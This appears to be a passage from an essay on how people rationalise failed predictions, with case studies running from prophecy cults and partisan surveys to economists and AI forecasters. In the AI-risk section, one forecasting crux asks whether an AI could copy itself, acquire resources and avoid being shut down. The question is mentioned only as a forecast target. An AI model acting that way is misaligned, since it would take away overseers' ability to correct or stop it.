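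Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning*, ran four randomized experiments in the United States and Denmark in which people read good or bad news about the economy. Supporters and opponents of the government both changed their beliefs about the economy to match the news, but they disagreed about who was responsible. Supporters credited the government with good news and blamed something else for bad news, and opponents did the reverse. When Bisgaard let some people answer in their own words, they readily made arguments of this kind. Because the news each person read was chosen at random, the experiments come close to a symmetry test.

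Some unevenness in how partisans assign blame is still reasonable. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that the government's policies are good, and thinks the economy has a 70% chance of growing under good policies and a 40% chance under bad ones. If the economy shrinks, her confidence should fall to 67%. An opponent who started at 20% should fall to 11%. They can still disagree about whether the government caused the slump, but both should think less of its policies. Shifting the blame becomes unreasonable when bad news doesn't lower supporters' confidence in the government at all.

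### Forty-nine voters and the September 11 attacks

In October 2004, Prasad, Perrin and colleagues confronted voters in person with evidence against something they had said they believed (*There Must Be a Reason*, 2009). The researchers had posted 1,062 questionnaires to people in strongly Republican precincts and received 246 usable replies. About 73% of respondents said that Saddam Hussein had either been directly responsible for the attacks of September 11, 2001 or given substantial help to those who were. The researchers then interviewed 49 Bush voters who had given one of these answers and showed them newspaper reports that the official commission on the attacks had found no such link, and that Bush himself denied having claimed one.

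| Reply | Number of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denied having believed in the link | 7 | A man said he had meant Afghanistan |
| Accepted that there was no link | 1 | He said Bush should have made this plain from the start |
| Argued against the evidence | 5 | Saddam paid for terrorism, so he must have been involved |
| Gave other reasons for the war | Nearly a third | Saddam would have had to be dealt with sooner or later |
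| Would not discuss it | 8 or 9, by subtraction | "I'm gonna pass on this one, for now" |
| Kept the belief without giving a reason | 5 | "we still can have our opinions" |
| Inferred a link from the war itself | 7 | Bush would not have invaded a country at random |

The people who gave other reasons for the war come closest to offering a saving caveat. They kept their core claim, that the invasion was right, by denying that it had ever depended on September 11. That is a fair reply from anyone who had supported the war because of the weapons, but the interviews can't show who had, because nobody recorded their reasons in 2003. Even the man who accepted that there was no link to September 11 did not regret voting for Bush.

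Prasad and colleagues chose Bush as a source because these voters trusted him, and they describe his words as a denial of the link. But in the sentence they read out, Bush said his administration "never said that the 9/11 attacks were orchestrated between Saddam and Al Qaeda". He denied making the accusation without saying it was false, and he added in the same remarks that there had been numerous contacts between the two. A voter could reasonably conclude that the president still suspected Saddam. The interviews are good evidence that people give many different replies when challenged, but weaker evidence that these voters would have resisted a plain retraction.

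### Do people believe what they tell pollsters?

Seven of the 49 said that they had never believed in the link, so the questionnaire had probably overstated how common the belief was. Some survey answers may also be partisan cheerleading, in which people give the answer that flatters their party without believing it, because it does them no harm and shows which side they are on. Evidence against such an answer doesn't threaten anything they believe.

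In 2015 John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber reported two experiments in which small payments for correct answers to factual questions cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid people a little for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had apparently been guessing in their party's favour.

The gap does not always narrow that much. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a study in which 2,700 people judged claims such as one that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Each person first chose one of five news articles on the subject, some from left-leaning and some from right-leaning sources. Partisans remained divided even when the researchers offered money for correct answers. Payment is an imperfect test of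 sincerity, because a Republican who thinks the official unemployment figures are rigged can still report them to earn a dollar.

In another experiment, researchers taught people politically awkward figures and then paid some of them to report the figures accurately. The paid participants gave fewer flattering wrong answers, but they were more biased when judging whether the figures were credible. Like the people in Bisgaard's experiments, they conceded the facts and disputed what followed from them.

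Partisans may also be sincerely trying to get things right. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people trust sources from their own party because they think fellow partisans know more and have better values. But an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so neither team should have started out better informed, yet people still accepted information more readily when it favoured their own team.

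### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of believers explaining away a failure. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from space had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers pretended to believe so they could join the group. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

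In her caveat, she accepted that there had been no flood and blamed an unstated assumption that God would not change his mind, an explanation nobody could check. The psychologists reported that the group had avoided publicity before the failure and sought it eagerly afterwards, because winning converts would make its members feel less foolish. They expected believers to respond this way only if they held the belief deeply, had made sacrifices for it that they could not easily undo, faced a clear refutation, recognised it as one, and had other believers around them. The following year Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and try to reduce that discomfort.

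*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's papers, some of which an archive had only recently unsealed. Kelly is an independent scholar, not the philosopher Thomas Kelly who defended uneven scrutiny. He shows that the group had been looking for converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, sent warnings to editors, and a magazine printed them in September and October. When Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December, the psychologists counted it as part of the quiet period, but they presented a similar talk with an airman on 18 December as an example of recruiting.

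Kelly's evidence about the night itself is more damaging. Martin had told the group that Riecken was spiritually important, and he played along. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and pretended to receive messages from space. The book therefore can't show what Martin's followers would have done without the observers' encouragement.

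Kelly also says that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. Their notes record recruiting that they played down in print, but researchers who expect a pattern can sincerely see it in mixed evidence. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about the article, points out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team reacted to a failed prediction much as they said the group had.

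It is less clear that Martin gave up her beliefs. Kelly writes that she recanted, citing her statement to a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". In these remarks they abandoned the prophecy as Martin first gave it, but they also changed what it meant so that it did not quite fail. Both still believed in messages from space. Kelly replies that Festinger's team claimed belief in the prophecy itself survived, and by that standard he is right. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the couple's and Martin's belief in UFOs deepened.

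Other groups have rarely behaved as the book predicts. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described Pentecostals who had waited in shelters for a nuclear attack. They came out believing that God had tested them, but they did not try harder to convert anyone. Later researchers found that failed predictions reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed many such cases and concluded that groups often survive. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes this, arguing that the collections contain too many survivors because scholars can more easily find a group that survived than one that fell apart within weeks. Of five groups that an earlier review had listed as survivors, Kelly says that two collapsed at once, one lost most of its strength and the fate of another cannot be verified.

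The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended dissonance theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), answering a magazine article that drew on the criticism of the book. They say that thousands of experiments now support the theory, and that it never predicted that believers would always become more convinced or stay that way. The five conditions published in 1956 support their claim that the theory didn't predict this would always happen. But the book also says that Martin and the Laugheads kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting", so its defenders can't claim that it allowed for the group's collapse.

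### What the 2024 replication tested

The magazine article also relied on an experiment by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), which tested a prediction of dissonance theory unrelated to failed prophecies on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. The researchers asked some students to write an essay in favour of raising tuition fees at their university, which most of them opposed. They told some of these students that they were free to refuse and gave the others little choice. A third group wrote about something neutral. Students who write the essay freely can't excuse it by saying that someone made them do it, so the theory predicts that they will feel more discomfort and reduce it by becoming more favourable to higher fees.

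Students who had written in favour of higher fees ended up less opposed to them than students who had written a neutral essay, but whether they had felt free to refuse made no significant difference. The second comparison matters most, because anyone who spends time inventing arguments for higher fees may find some of them persuasive, even without dissonance. The replication averaged 1,274 people per group, compared with ten in the 1983 experiment it was based on.

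The Harmon-Joneses object that even the students with little choice rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt dissonance. One merit of this objection is that researchers can test it by repeating the experiment with a firmer instruction. But in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer, yet the results were counted as support for the theory. Other critics blamed the pandemic or the length of the essays. Sleegers and colleagues ask whether anyone would have mentioned either factor if the experiment had supported the theory.

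Two reanalyses found that students who felt freer had changed their views more, as the theory predicts. However, students with strong views might both resent the task and keep their views, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues accept that their result does not refute the theory, since they tested only one of the methods for studying it. The Harmon-Joneses are less convincing when they suggest that the journalist left out their side's arguments because of dissonance, since almost any criticism of the theory could be counted as evidence for it in the same way.

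### Did Marxists rescue Marx?

Popper thought Marx's theory of history had made testable predictions that failed, and that Marx's followers saved it by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence. Lakatos listed four of these predictions in a 1973 lecture: workers would become poorer in absolute terms, the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society, socialist societies would be free of revolutions, and the interests of socialist countries would not conflict with one another. He said Marxists had explained every failure with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

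Lakatos's description is unfair when applied to Russia, which was far from the most advanced society in 1917. In 1881 Marx told the Russian socialist Vera Zasulich that his account of how capitalism developed applied only to western Europe. The next year he and Engels wrote that Russia's communal landholding could become the starting point for communism if a Russian revolution set off workers' revolutions in the West. They wrote this caveat 35 years before the revolution, and people could check its condition, which was not met when revolution in Germany failed. Lakatos's description fits Stalin's change of mind much better. In December 1924 Stalin argued that Russia could build socialism alone, although he had written the opposite that spring.

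British wages rose considerably in the later nineteenth century, and many Marxists replied that Marx had meant workers would become poorer relative to their employers. Marx gave them some support in *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low". Lenin added that profits from empire allowed employers to buy off some workers. Engels had suggested something similar in 1858, so Lenin did not invent the idea to meet his own difficulty. But if colonial profits had been holding wages up, losing the colonies should have hurt wages. In western Europe, wages rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, as Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands lost their empires. A defender can answer that unfair trade replaced colonial rule, but that requires another auxiliary assumption.

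Soviet leaders blamed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 on counter-revolutionaries and foreign agents. This explanation was convenient because they could have used it for any uprising in a socialist country, just as parapsychologists can blame a failed experiment on the presence of a sceptical observer.

The Marxist sociologist Michael Burawoy answered in 1990 by applying Lakatos's own standard. He argued that some branches of Marxism had grown by facing up to failed predictions, while the official Soviet version had degenerated. One of his best examples is Leon Trotsky, who argued in 1906 that Russian workers could take power before workers in richer countries did. Trotsky was right about that but wrong to expect that the workers of western Europe would come to their aid.

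Eduard Bernstein was a Marxist who accepted the evidence against Marx's predictions instead of explaining it away. In 1899 he argued that workers were not getting poorer, that the middle class was not disappearing and that socialists should stop expecting capitalism to collapse. He had spent years in exile for the German Social Democrats, and Engels had made him one of his literary executors, so he had a lot to lose. The party condemned his views in 1903 but let him stay.

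## Forecasters asked about predictions that failed

Marx gave no dates for most of his predictions, so his followers could argue for decades about whether he had been wrong. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that were easier to check. He asked specialists in world politics how likely certain events were within the next few years, then asked them about the results once that time had passed. Those who had been wrong often said they had nearly been right, and they gave up little of the thinking behind their forecasts.

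### Experts who were almost right

Tetlock reported two of these studies in a 1998 paper subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right*. In the first, 94 specialists judged how easily small changes to the past, such as an assassin missing his target, could have had large effects. These changes are called close-call counterfactuals. Tetlock also measured how strongly the specialists believed in general theories that imply such accidents matter little. A specialist who thinks that nuclear weapons reliably deter war, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost led to one. The specialists tended to reject a close call when it conflicted with a theory they held.

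Some of this is reasonable, since anyone with good evidence that deterrence works should think the crisis was less dangerous than it looked. But that view of the crisis comes from the theory, so the specialist can't use it as further support for the theory.

In the second study, experts forecast political events about five years ahead. In 1988, some judged whether the Communist Party would still rule the Soviet Union in 1993. Others judged whether white minority rule would survive in South Africa, and whether Quebec would leave Canada. The party lost power in 1991, South Africans of all races voted in 1994, and Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%. Tetlock then asked the experts how far they agreed with various defences of their forecasts. The table lists the main defences from this study and his later work, with invented examples.

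| Defence | What a forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| Almost right | "The plotters of August 1991 nearly saved the Soviet Union." |
| Off on timing | "Quebec will leave. It will just take longer." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these things, so my mistake tells you nothing about my theory." |
| Outside shock | "I couldn't have known that Gorbachev would lose control of the economy." |
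| Conditions not met | "I said white rule would last if the government held its nerve, and it didn't." |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it." |

Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with these defences more than experts whose forecasts had succeeded, which is unsurprising because someone who was right has nothing to defend. But if a failed forecast was almost right, the successful opposing forecast was almost wrong, and accurate forecasters rarely volunteered this. In both studies, the defences appealed most to experts who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity, which means they liked firm answers and disliked complicated explanations.

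Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives a better measure of how much the defences protected experts' views. Before the outcome was known, he asked experts how likely it would be if their own view was right, and how likely if the main rival view was right. He could then use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much each expert's confidence should change. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and gives an outcome a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. If that outcome occurs, her confidence should drop to 57%.

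Tetlock sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. After an unexpected result, foxes changed their estimates by 59% of the amount their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up at 67% and a typical hedgehog at 76%. These figures are stronger evidence than the ratings of defences, because the experts had set the standard themselves before they knew the outcome. But the experts weren't assigned a thinking style, so the difference may have another cause. A lifetime's work on one big idea may produce both the hedgehog style and the reluctance to give up the idea.

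Tetlock warned that some of the defences may be correct. He pointed out that readers can call a willingness to consider close calls open-mindedness or excuse-making, depending on whose theory it helps. A near miss can even support the theory behind a failed forecast. Suppose one expert predicted that Quebec would vote for independence because her theory implied about 52% support, while a rival's theory implied 45%, and either figure could easily be three points out (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). Someone who knew only that independence had lost should cut the odds favouring her theory over his to about a quarter of their original value. But the actual vote of 49.4% is about twice as likely on her theory as on his, so someone who knew it should double the original odds.

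This works only when someone can measure how close the result was. Counting votes is easy, but estimating how near the 1991 coup came to succeeding depends on theories about Soviet politics, including the one in dispute.

### The letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010 America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, planned to lower interest rates and encourage employment by buying $600 billion of government bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing. A group of economists, investors and commentators wrote an open letter asking its chairman, Ben Bernanke, to stop. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that they would publish it as newspaper advertisements. "The planned asset purchases risk currency debasement and inflation," they wrote (*An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, Manhattan Institute website). They also doubted that the purchases would promote employment, and worried that they would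 distort financial markets.

By the autumn of 2014, unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. By December, inflation had been below the Federal Reserve's 2% target for over 30 months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at December 17, 2014 Meeting of the FOMC* (2014). Bloomberg News (2014) asked the signatories what they now thought of the letter. It interviewed nine, and everyone who commented stood by it.

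Several of them gave answers from Tetlock's list. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, still expected inflation to pass 2% and joked that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". The economist Geoffrey Wood came closest to conceding, saying that they should probably be more cautious about timing. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to something he had written the year before: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date."

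Ferguson did well on the prior-commitment test, because the word "risk" was in the letter from the start. A risk can also be real even if nothing goes wrong. But the years without serious inflation should still have made the signatories less confident. Suppose one of them had been 80% sure that the policy was dangerous, and thought that a dangerous policy had a 40% chance of causing serious inflation within four years, compared with 5% for a harmless one. After four years without it, his confidence should have fallen to 72%, so he could keep warning about inflation, but less forcefully.

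The missing date is a bigger problem. US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after a pandemic disrupted supplies and the government and the Federal Reserve responded on a much larger scale than in 2010. Someone defending an undated warning could claim this as a success, even though it came more than eleven years later and had other obvious causes.

James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said that there was plenty of inflation, "not at the checkout counter, necessarily, but on Wall Street". Richard Bove, a bank analyst, similarly argued that prices had gone up dramatically where the Federal Reserve had put its money. They had a point, since the signatories had predicted distorted markets and share prices had risen steeply. But the letter listed inflation and distorted markets as separate dangers, so counting higher share prices as inflation treats one correct prediction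 as two.

The Stanford economist John Taylor said that everything the letter mentioned had happened, and called the recovery the slowest America had ever had. But to tell whether the purchases helped employment, one would need to know how slow the recovery would have been without them. Recovery could be slow after an unusually bad crisis even if the purchases helped.

The interviews can't show what all the signatories thought, because some declined to comment and others did not reply. Someone who had quietly changed his mind would have had little reason to call a reporter back. More than seven years after the letter, a hostile critic writing for Equitable Growth knew of no signatory who had apologised or rethought his position, but this evidence also depends on who spoke publicly.

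A supporter of the policy also had to explain the missing inflation. In *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014), a post on Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner admits that he had thought quantitative easing could cause inflation and had favoured it for that reason. He believed that rising prices had helped America recover in 1933 and hoped they would do so again. He kept this belief and blamed the 2% target, which he thought had convinced people that prices would rise slowly however much money the Federal Reserve created. He also blamed the interest the Federal Reserve paid banks on the money they kept there. Unlike "I don't know when", this explanation can be tested. If Glasner is right, a central bank that credibly raises its target should get more inflation from the same purchases.

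At least one prominent official changed his mind. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against further easing in 2011 because he worried about inflation, but by the end of 2014 he was voting against tightening because inflation was too low. *Hawks crying wolf* (2014), a newspaper column, calls him the only prominent exception among those who had issued dire warnings. It says Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed had warned of rising inflation every year from 2008 to 2014. The column is good evidence about Plosser but weak evidence that changes of mind like Kocherlakota's were rare, because the columnist was attacking the people he counted and did not describe a systematic search.

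### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments, in which he identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions that resolve within a year or two. In 2022 he and his colleagues brought some of them together with specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, disease and AI. The tournament had 169 forecasters, according to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023). The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

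Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much, even though participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

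That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should expect fairly ordinary years first and trouble later. Unlike Tetlock's earlier experts, these forecasters had not yet had a prediction fail. They were rejecting each other's arguments, which is easier to justify than rejecting a result.

Critics of the tournament thought the two sides had not engaged enough. So in 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree, which they reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped choose the other half, who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and held video calls in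 which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, meaning that humanity goes extinct or collapses permanently.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
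| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |
| Made no change | 1 | 5 |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' median at the start and 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, which they had not expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. They still thought AI was dangerous, but had changed an auxiliary assumption about how society would respond. A fourth participant moved some probability to scenarios in which AI takes control without killing everyone. A fifth cited new evidence about how often early humans had driven related species extinct, and the sixth gave no reason.

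The sceptics' reasons were more varied. One raised a forecast after realising that a disaster leading to extinction after 2100 could also count, and another because most other people's forecasts were higher. A third, who had started at one in 100 million, told the group there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that the forecast was therefore already too low. This sceptic raised it tenfold, and later raised it again with "frankly very little in the way of logic". The first of these two increases followed the rule that a forecast should already take account of the changes the forecaster expects to make, which Dorst's discussion of predictable shifts of opinion also relies on.

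The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. On average, even this crux would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

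Part of the reason is arithmetical. By the same rule, today's forecast should already equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A consistent forecaster who is this confident will expect only small changes, so expecting them doesn't show stubbornness.

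Another possible reason, which Rosenberg and colleagues mention and which matters more for later disputes, is that participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who fears AI may take "resists being shut down" to mean that a system defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may expect a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. The sceptic can then dismiss such a result as trivial, and has that caveat ready years in advance. The caveat is fair if the case really is trivial, but to keep the sceptic from applying it to every case, the two sides would have had to describe a serious one beforehand.

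The two groups summarised each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. They disagreed most about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Scientists who have worked with their opponents report more change in beliefs, though they were testing narrower claims. About 34% of those questioned for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said beliefs had shifted.

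Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the specialists had expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the results that year and found that superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, while specialists had given it 8.6%.

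Both groups had therefore underestimated progress, the specialists by less. On this question alone, the result favours the specialists' outlook by nearly four to one. But the two groups were about equally accurate across the questions that had resolved, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. A superforecaster could accept that AI had arrived sooner than expected and keep a low forecast of extinction. To be consistent, they would have to show that this forecast never depended much on AI being slow, but one of the sceptics' arguments in 2023 was that "2100 is too soon".

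### Marcus and LeCun on language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with older, rule-based methods. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which did far better than its predecessor on many exams. Marcus replied in later essays that by "wall" he had meant a limit on reliability, since the new systems still made up facts and reasoned badly.

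Marcus had already said some of this in the 2022 essay, where he objected that the measures on which larger models improved did not capture comprehension. But comprehension is hard to measure, and a reader who saw only the title would have expected the following year to go differently. Marcus was more exact in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks that he thought AI would not manage by 2029. One was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. If AI does these tasks in time, he can't easily say that he meant something else.

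In July 2025 Marcus argued that recent successes had vindicated him, because the systems did better when they could write and run computer code, which follows explicit rules. He accepted that the systems had improved but denied that neural networks alone deserved the credit. This saving caveat is consistent with what he had long recommended, and anyone can check it by testing the same model with and without code. That month's Olympiad results were awkward for his argument. Google DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 had relied on a formal proof checker, as Marcus would have predicted, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both said that their gold-medal systems of 2025 worked in ordinary language. OpenAI also said that its model had no tools.

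In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this. He concluded that a system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, people were posting chatbots' correct answers to questions about it.

A defender of LeCun could say that the chatbots had learned the answer from discussions of his interview. This is plausible for one famous example, but if it were the full explanation, they would fail on new ones, such as a cup on a tray that someone slides across a moving train. If a model trained only on text handles many new examples, then either the information was in the text or the model worked it out. LeCun later broadened his argument, estimating in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about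 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text for a large language model. That difference may explain why children learn about objects so efficiently, but it doesn't explain why the prediction about the table failed.

LeCun also offered a mathematical argument in talks from 2023. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and errors are independent, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

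P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate per token (e) of 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet from late 2024 developers released models that write out long chains of working, often thousands of tokens, and do better on hard problems as a result. The formula is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error was wrong for these systems. LeCun had said that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He would have needed to settle in 2023 whether training a model to check its own work counts as one for the answer to be worth much now.

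None of this refutes LeCun's core claim that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He held that view while working for Meta, which built such models, so money doesn't explain how he came to it. Since he left in late 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach, he has had money as well as his reputation at stake.

### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate programming in early 2027 and build superhuman AI by the end of that year. Their reputations depend on rapid progress, just as Marcus's and LeCun's depend on the limits of language models. In a note to the scenario, they forecast that "mid-2025 agents will score 85%" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. By the end of August 2025, the best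 models scored about 75%.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the scenario's 23 months from publication to automated programming would become 35, moving the date from March 2027 to March 2028. They had already lengthened their forecasts in late 2025 and have kept publishing revisions since.

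The forecasters in Tetlock's studies and the signatories of the Bernanke letter rarely gave a number for their own error. But authors who grade themselves also decide what counts as a prediction, and they can more easily call a qualitative prediction "on track" than a numerical one. An outsider with the same list might have graded the qualitative predictions more harshly or more kindly.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the AI 2027 scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published it, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. This looks like the "off on timing" defence, but the evidence for it predates any failed prediction. The forecasts they released alongside the scenario included median dates after 2027, and Kokotajlo had mentioned 2028 in interviews that April. But they had put 2027 in the title, and many readers took it as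 the date the authors expected.

The difference affects how much a 2027 without superhuman AI should count against them. Suppose one forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving that year and a sceptic gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds on the first forecaster's outlook relative to the sceptic's should fall by only 18%, because both thought that outcome likely. If it does arrive, the odds should rise tenfold. The missed score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be stronger evidence about the authors' view of AI than the end of 2027 will be, unless the scenario comes true.

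## Researchers and companies with money at stake

Marcus, LeCun and *AI 2027* chose their own sides in the argument about AI, so it is hard to tell how far their interests shaped their opinions. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues randomly assigned people to opposite sides of the same lawsuit. Those who knew their side before reading the evidence interpreted it in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Later experiments found similar biases in auditors, and in debaters who earned nothing by believing what they argued.

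### A motorcycle accident in Texas

The researchers used documents from a real case in which a car hit a motorcycle from behind and the motorcyclist wanted $100,000. No witness saw the collision, and the driver admitted that he had been drinking earlier that day. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, reused the case and described it as legally simple but open to very different verdicts.

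Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. One participant played the motorcyclist (the plaintiff) and another played the driver (the defendant). Both read the same 27 pages, and each knew the other had read them. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and paid legal fees for as long as they disagreed. If they failed to agree, each lost $25,000 in fees, and the plaintiff received the $30,560 that a judge had awarded, an amount neither participant knew beforehand. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to them.

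Before bargaining, participants wrote down what they thought the judge had awarded and what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They earned an extra dollar if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the "judge" was really an expert the researchers had asked to value the case.

In the first experiment, published in 1993, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did, a difference of nearly half the actual award. The settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher than what defendants considered fair. They had little reason to bluff, because the researchers had told them the other side would not see their answers, according to a FindLaw review of such experiments.

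Pairs who disagreed more were less likely to settle, but this doesn't prove that biased predictions prevented agreement. A combative person might both expect to win and refuse to compromise. To separate these explanations, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some participants their side before they read the papers and wrote their estimates, and told others afterwards. By the time they bargained, everyone knew their side and had the same money at stake.

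When participants learned their side before reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. According to FindLaw, plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates differed only when they had known their side from the start.

Learning which side they were on gave participants no information about the judge's decision, so it should not have changed their predictions. But people who knew their side before reading could give more weight to the arguments that favoured it, while the others had to form an opinion before they knew which one would suit them. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Autor notes that once the researchers accounted for the differences in estimates, when participants learned their side no longer seemed to affect whether pairs settled.

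The participants had no prior view about this accident, so the experiment largely avoids the identification problem in studies of partisans. It is less clear that wishing to win caused the bias. Someone about to bargain for the motorcyclist has a practical reason to look for arguments on his side, and may then overrate them because they come to mind first. A company scientist who expects to defend a product at a meeting may read a trial the same way.

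### A smaller effect in a later experiment

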